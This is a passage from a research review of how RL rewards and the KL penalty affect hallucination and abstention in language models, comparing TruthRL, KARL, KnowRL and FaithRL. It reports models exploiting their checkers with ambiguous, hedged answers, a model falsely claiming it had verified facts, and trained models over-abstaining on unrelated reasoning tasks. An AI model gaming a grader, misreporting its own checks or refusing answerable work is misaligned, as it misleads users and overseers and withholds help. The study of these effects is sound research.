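The experiment also has no run without the KL penalty. Atmakuru and Goyal saw accuracy rise on held-out questions without a KL penalty, even as their models memorized false statements, so the penalty doesn't seem necessary for this kind of improvement. A chain of thought doesn't seem necessary either. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes improving factual recall with a right-or-wrong reward while forbidding the model to reason before answering. Reinforcement learning can thus improve access to facts when the model is trained on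 factual questions, so the narrow focus on maths and code in many training recipes is a more likely cause of rising hallucination rates than reasoning itself.

Comparing long and short reasoning across different questions can mislead, because hard questions produce both long reasoning and errors. Ma and Hewitt also report that, before training, the model used an average of 41 tokens on TriviaQA questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. Only experiments that vary the length of reasoning on the same questions can show how length affects accuracy.

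### How much of o3's result this could explain

Invented code runs don't directly explain the PersonQA gap, because that test asks about people. Each question is probably a fresh conversation, in which case hidden reasoning from earlier turns is irrelevant too. An outcome-only reward and missing tools could contribute to both the invented code runs and the PersonQA gap.

o3 attempts more questions than o1, and longer reasoning at answer time is a plausible cause. The extra attempts account for about 9 of the 17 points between the two models' hallucination rates, or more if they fell on harder questions. Changing only the effort setting raised o3-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA by 12 points, so a large enough effect is possible without any change in the weights.

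Two findings make it unlikely that longer reasoning explains the whole gap in hallucination rates between o1 and o3. First, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions than o1, whereas longer reasoning left most models' accuracy roughly unchanged. Second, o4-mini, released alongside o3, showed no consistent rise in hallucination as its reasoning grew longer, so its high rate seems to come from the trained model rather than from one effort setting. OpenAI hasn't published how long o1 and o3 reasoned on PersonQA, so longer reasoning could account for anywhere from none to most of the gap. If o3 did reason for much longer, about half is a reasonable guess.

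Dropping the KL penalty could still increase hallucination indirectly. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s comparison, answers grew longest in the run without any penalty. Dropping the penalty may let training lengthen a model's reasoning, and longer reasoning may make the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. The hallucination rate could then rise even if the model lost no knowledge. Comparing models trained with and without the penalty at the same reasoning length would separate this effect from a loss of knowledge.

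## Can a different reward lower hallucination while the penalty stays the same?

If the usual reward trains models to guess, scoring a wrong answer below an abstention should lower the hallucination rate even when the KL coefficient doesn't change. Several research groups have tried such rewards to reduce hallucination. Where they also trained a copy of the model with an outcome-only reward, comparing the two models gives evidence about what causes hallucination.

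### A three-way reward in a group of eight

The simplest of these rewards is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would calculate for three groups of eight responses.

| Group | Reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
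|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 3 abstentions, 1 wrong | Outcome-only | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Three-way | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 2 right, 3 abstentions, 3 wrong | Outcome-only | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Three-way | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |
| 0 right, 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | Outcome-only | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-way | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |

In the middle group, the three-way scores have a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so an abstention has an advantage of 0.125/0.78, or 0.16. Under this reward, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The model should therefore learn to decline questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

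### Changing only the reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty. Its outcome-only reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, which produces the same advantages as giving both 0. The results are averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without documents. The abstention and error rates can be calculated from the published figures.

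| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Hallucination rate (of all questions) | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (original model) | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% | 73% |
| | Outcome-only | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% | 71% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None (original model) | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% | 62% |
| | Outcome-only | 36.7% | 0% | 63.3% | 63% |
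| | Three-way | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 40% |

The outcome-only reward almost eliminated abstention in both models and raised the hallucination rate by 9 or 10 points. The three-way reward brought the rate far below its original level. The models also made fewer errors on the questions they attempted, so they weren't abstaining at random. But Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions than under the outcome-only reward, and Llama gave 6 fewer.

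*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same two models with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The models were trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and answered in at most 64 tokens with no chain of thought. The last row for each model gives the results for the paper's own reward.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Hallucination rate (of all questions) |
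|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (original model) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | Outcome-only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| | Three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | Outcome-only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| | Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Under the outcome-only reward, Qwen gave more right answers and more false ones, and abstained far less often, much as OpenAI's models did from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. This happened with a weak KL penalty and no chain of thought, so the pattern can occur without removing the penalty or using long reasoning. However, Qwen's error rate among attempted answers fell slightly, from 66% to 63%, while o3's was higher than o1's.

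Llama's hallucination rate fell by 12 points under the same outcome-only reward. The original model rarely abstained, so its abstention rate could not fall much, and its accuracy rose by 18 points. Whether an outcome-only reward raises the hallucination rate on factual questions therefore depends partly on how often the model abstained before training.

### Rewarding abstention only when no attempt succeeds

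Both models lost some of their original accuracy when trained with the three-way reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, like the last one in the worked example. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that affected abstention, and all of them made abstention more likely. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same score, so the model could learn nothing more from the reward.

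KARL tries to avoid this by using the group's eight answers to estimate whether the model can answer the question. If at least one is right, each right answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1. If none is right, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. After GRPO's normalisation, this gives the same advantages as the worked example's outcome-only reward when the group contains a right answer, and the same as its three-way reward when it doesn't.

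Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an outcome-only reward, which gives the model time to improve its recall before it learns to abstain. In the second, all the questions use KARL's rule. Both models ended up more accurate and hallucinated less than before training, but they hallucinated more than under the three-way reward.

Which reward is better depends on how much a wrong answer counts against the model. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward on Llama (26 points to 23 per hundred questions) but lower on Qwen (2 to 7). Gao, Huang and colleagues use a different combined score, which favours KARL on both models because it counts heavily against frequent abstention.

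The group is also only a rough guide to what a model knows. Suppose a model guesses an obscure chemist's birth year correctly 20% of the time. At least one of eight guesses would be right 83% of the time, so KARL would usually discourage abstaining even though most of the model's guesses are wrong. With four guesses, the chance drops to 59%. When Gao, Huang and colleagues reduced the group size to four, Llama abstained on 57% of questions and its accuracy fell to 32%.

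The choice of training questions mattered as much as the reward rule. Training only on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time produced a model that abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and gave false answers to 51%. A reward for abstaining has little effect if the model can already answer most of the training questions.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) worked with models that reason at length, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. A right answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so on this part of the reward, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. GPT-4o-mini also splits the reasoning into statements and checks them against Wikipedia, and the model earns up to 1 point based on the share found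 to be supported. Correct formatting adds 1 point, and incorrect formatting subtracts 1.

The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different parts of this reward and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese equivalent. Each cell gives the hallucination rate over all questions, then the abstention rate. The last row is the closest to an outcome-only baseline because a refusal there scores the same as a wrong answer.

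| Reward | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0%, 20.3% | 68.3%, 25.7% |
| Format and fact check | 80.7%, 17.3% | 75.3%, 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7%, 37.3% | 41.0%, 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7%, 40.7% | 58.3%, 35.0% |
| All three, but a refusal scores −1 | 78.7%, 20.3% | 84.3%, 8.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the credit for refusing. Without that credit, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA returned to its original level, even with the fact check still in place. Adding the fact check to the answer reward lowered the rate by 3 points on SimpleQA, well within the margin of error of about 8 points, and raised it by 17 points on the Chinese test. Accuracy on SimpleQA stayed between 1% and 2% throughout, so the model learned to decline questions rather than recall more answers.

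When a refusal scored −1, the model still refused more often early in training, perhaps because it was learning to avoid wrong answers. Later it refused less and gave more false answers. A short run could therefore make an outcome-only reward look safer than it is.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, switched the KL penalty off. Their models answered questions from supplied documents, and for some questions a necessary document was missing, so that the right response was "I don't know". The reward depends on the original model's share of correct responses, $x_0$, and its share of hallucinations, $y_0$. A correct response scores $y_0$, a needless refusal 0 and a hallucination $-x_0$. When the documents do contain the answer, answering pays if the chance of being right is above

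$$
\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}
$$

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally gave 59.2% correct responses and 16.3% hallucinations on MuSiQue, the dataset used for training. At those rates the threshold is 78%, so a model that starts out reliable has to be more confident before it answers.

FaithRL also assigns credit by reasoning step. A checking model labels each sentence as supported or unsupported by the necessary evidence. Training then reinforces only the supported sentences in a response with a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported sentences in a response with a negative one. An unsupported sentence that precedes a right answer therefore gets no reinforcement, whereas FSPO would discourage it.

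These are averages over three datasets, where "correct" includes declining a question that the documents can't answer:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Needless refusals | Hallucination rate (of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (original model) | 67.8% | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| | Outcome-only | 82.8% | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| | Three-way | 82.2% | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| | FaithRL | 82.4% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
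| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None (original model) | 62.3% | 7.3% | 30.4% |
| | Outcome-only | 80.7% | 3.2% | 16.1% |
| | Three-way | 81.2% | 5.7% | 13.1% |
| | FaithRL | 84.3% | 5.9% | 9.8% |

Qwen's hallucination rate was 8.8% with the new scores but without step credit, and 12.0% with step credit but without the new scores. Both changes helped, but most of the improvement again came from how the reward treats errors and refusals.

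Even the outcome-only reward lowered the hallucination rate in this experiment, presumably with no KL penalty. It gave credit for refusing when a document was missing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao) similarly rewarded refusals on unanswerable maths problems. Training without a penalty therefore doesn't have to increase hallucination. But this experiment tests reading, so a model could do well on it even if it had forgotten facts it once knew, such as birth years.

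Checking reasoning steps doesn't reliably lower hallucination. Gui, Li and colleagues also tested FSPO, a step-checking method that Li and Ng describe in a later version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). Qwen's hallucination rate was 18.3% with FSPO, higher than the 14.4% with the outcome-only reward.

### Long answers

A biography or an explanation has no single right answer, so an outcome-only baseline isn't possible. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

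$$
\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,J
$$

The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a KL penalty, then averaged the results over six tests:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
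|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many true statements about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the reward mostly stopped such off-topic answers.

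Reinforcement learning produced only about half of the main model's 23-point gain in precision. The rest came from an earlier step, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers and raised precision to 55.9%.

### Costs of rewarding factuality

Excessive abstention can spread to tasks the model wasn't trained on. After training with the three-way reward, Gao, Huang and colleagues' Llama model declined 28% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and its accuracy there fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL, accuracy fell only to 62.5%. FaithRL caused a similar drop in accuracy that its averages don't show. Qwen correctly answered 54% of the answerable MuSiQue questions with FaithRL, compared with 66% with the outcome-only reward.

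Models can also exploit the checker. When Gao, Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as either right or uncertain. They switched to searching for phrases such as "I don't know", but a response containing one could still make a claim. In one example, a model trained with the three-way reward said that a chicken population would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome, and this counted as an abstention. Hedging of this kind could account for some of the fall in hallucination under the three-way reward.

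The choice of checker may also matter. In KnowRL, the SimpleQA hallucination rate was 58% with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and 64% with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, though a gap of that size could be chance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people verify their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response.

Their reward also covers only the final answer. Their trained model's reasoning about Bellevue Hospital in New York includes the claim that the address should be correct because the model has "verified it before". The model had no way to look anything up, so this claim is much like o3's claims to have run code.

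Checking the reasoning too would take more compute. FaithRL needed 13.7% more GPU time than plain GRPO, but its answers had only about 3.5 reasoning steps each, and every training question came with the evidence needed to answer it. For long answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time per check from two minutes to under five seconds, using 32 high-end GPUs for the checker alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes avoiding web searches during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and using a reward model to judge truthfulness.

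### The KL penalty under a better reward

The three-way reward lowered hallucination in KARL, which used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and in FaithRL, which used no KL penalty. So a model can learn to abstain without a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. But the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the penalty reduces hallucination further. Ren, Qiao and colleagues also tried their reward with DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which normally have no KL penalty, and got SimpleQA hallucination rates of 59% and 61%, close to the 58% from their main method. However, it's unclear whether they removed the penalty in those runs, and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

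In one KARL variant, all of the first stage used the outcome-only reward. Llama stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, even though that stage rewarded abstention, because the policy no longer produced any abstentions for training to reinforce. The KL penalty pulled the policy towards a model that abstained 6% of the time, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to bring abstention back.

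A stronger penalty might help prevent the opposite failure, in which a model abstains on everything, but nobody seems to have tested this. The original Llama model was right on 41% of the questions it attempted, so its attempts scored −0.18 on average under the three-way reward. If it treated every question alike, the formula for the optimal policy would give an attempt rate of almost zero with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, 16% with 0.04 and 73% with 0.1. GRPO's normalisation would usually make the penalty weaker than the formula assumes.

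Chen, Asai and colleagues made the only direct comparison of KL coefficients under a factuality reward, and found that the larger coefficient kept the model's answers from becoming very short. The penalty may therefore be most useful for protecting qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Testing this would take four runs from the same model, pairing each reward (outcome-only or three-way) with each coefficient (zero or about 0.1). If the penalty reduced false answers only under the outcome-only reward, it would be compensating for a bad reward, and fixing the reward would be the better remedy.
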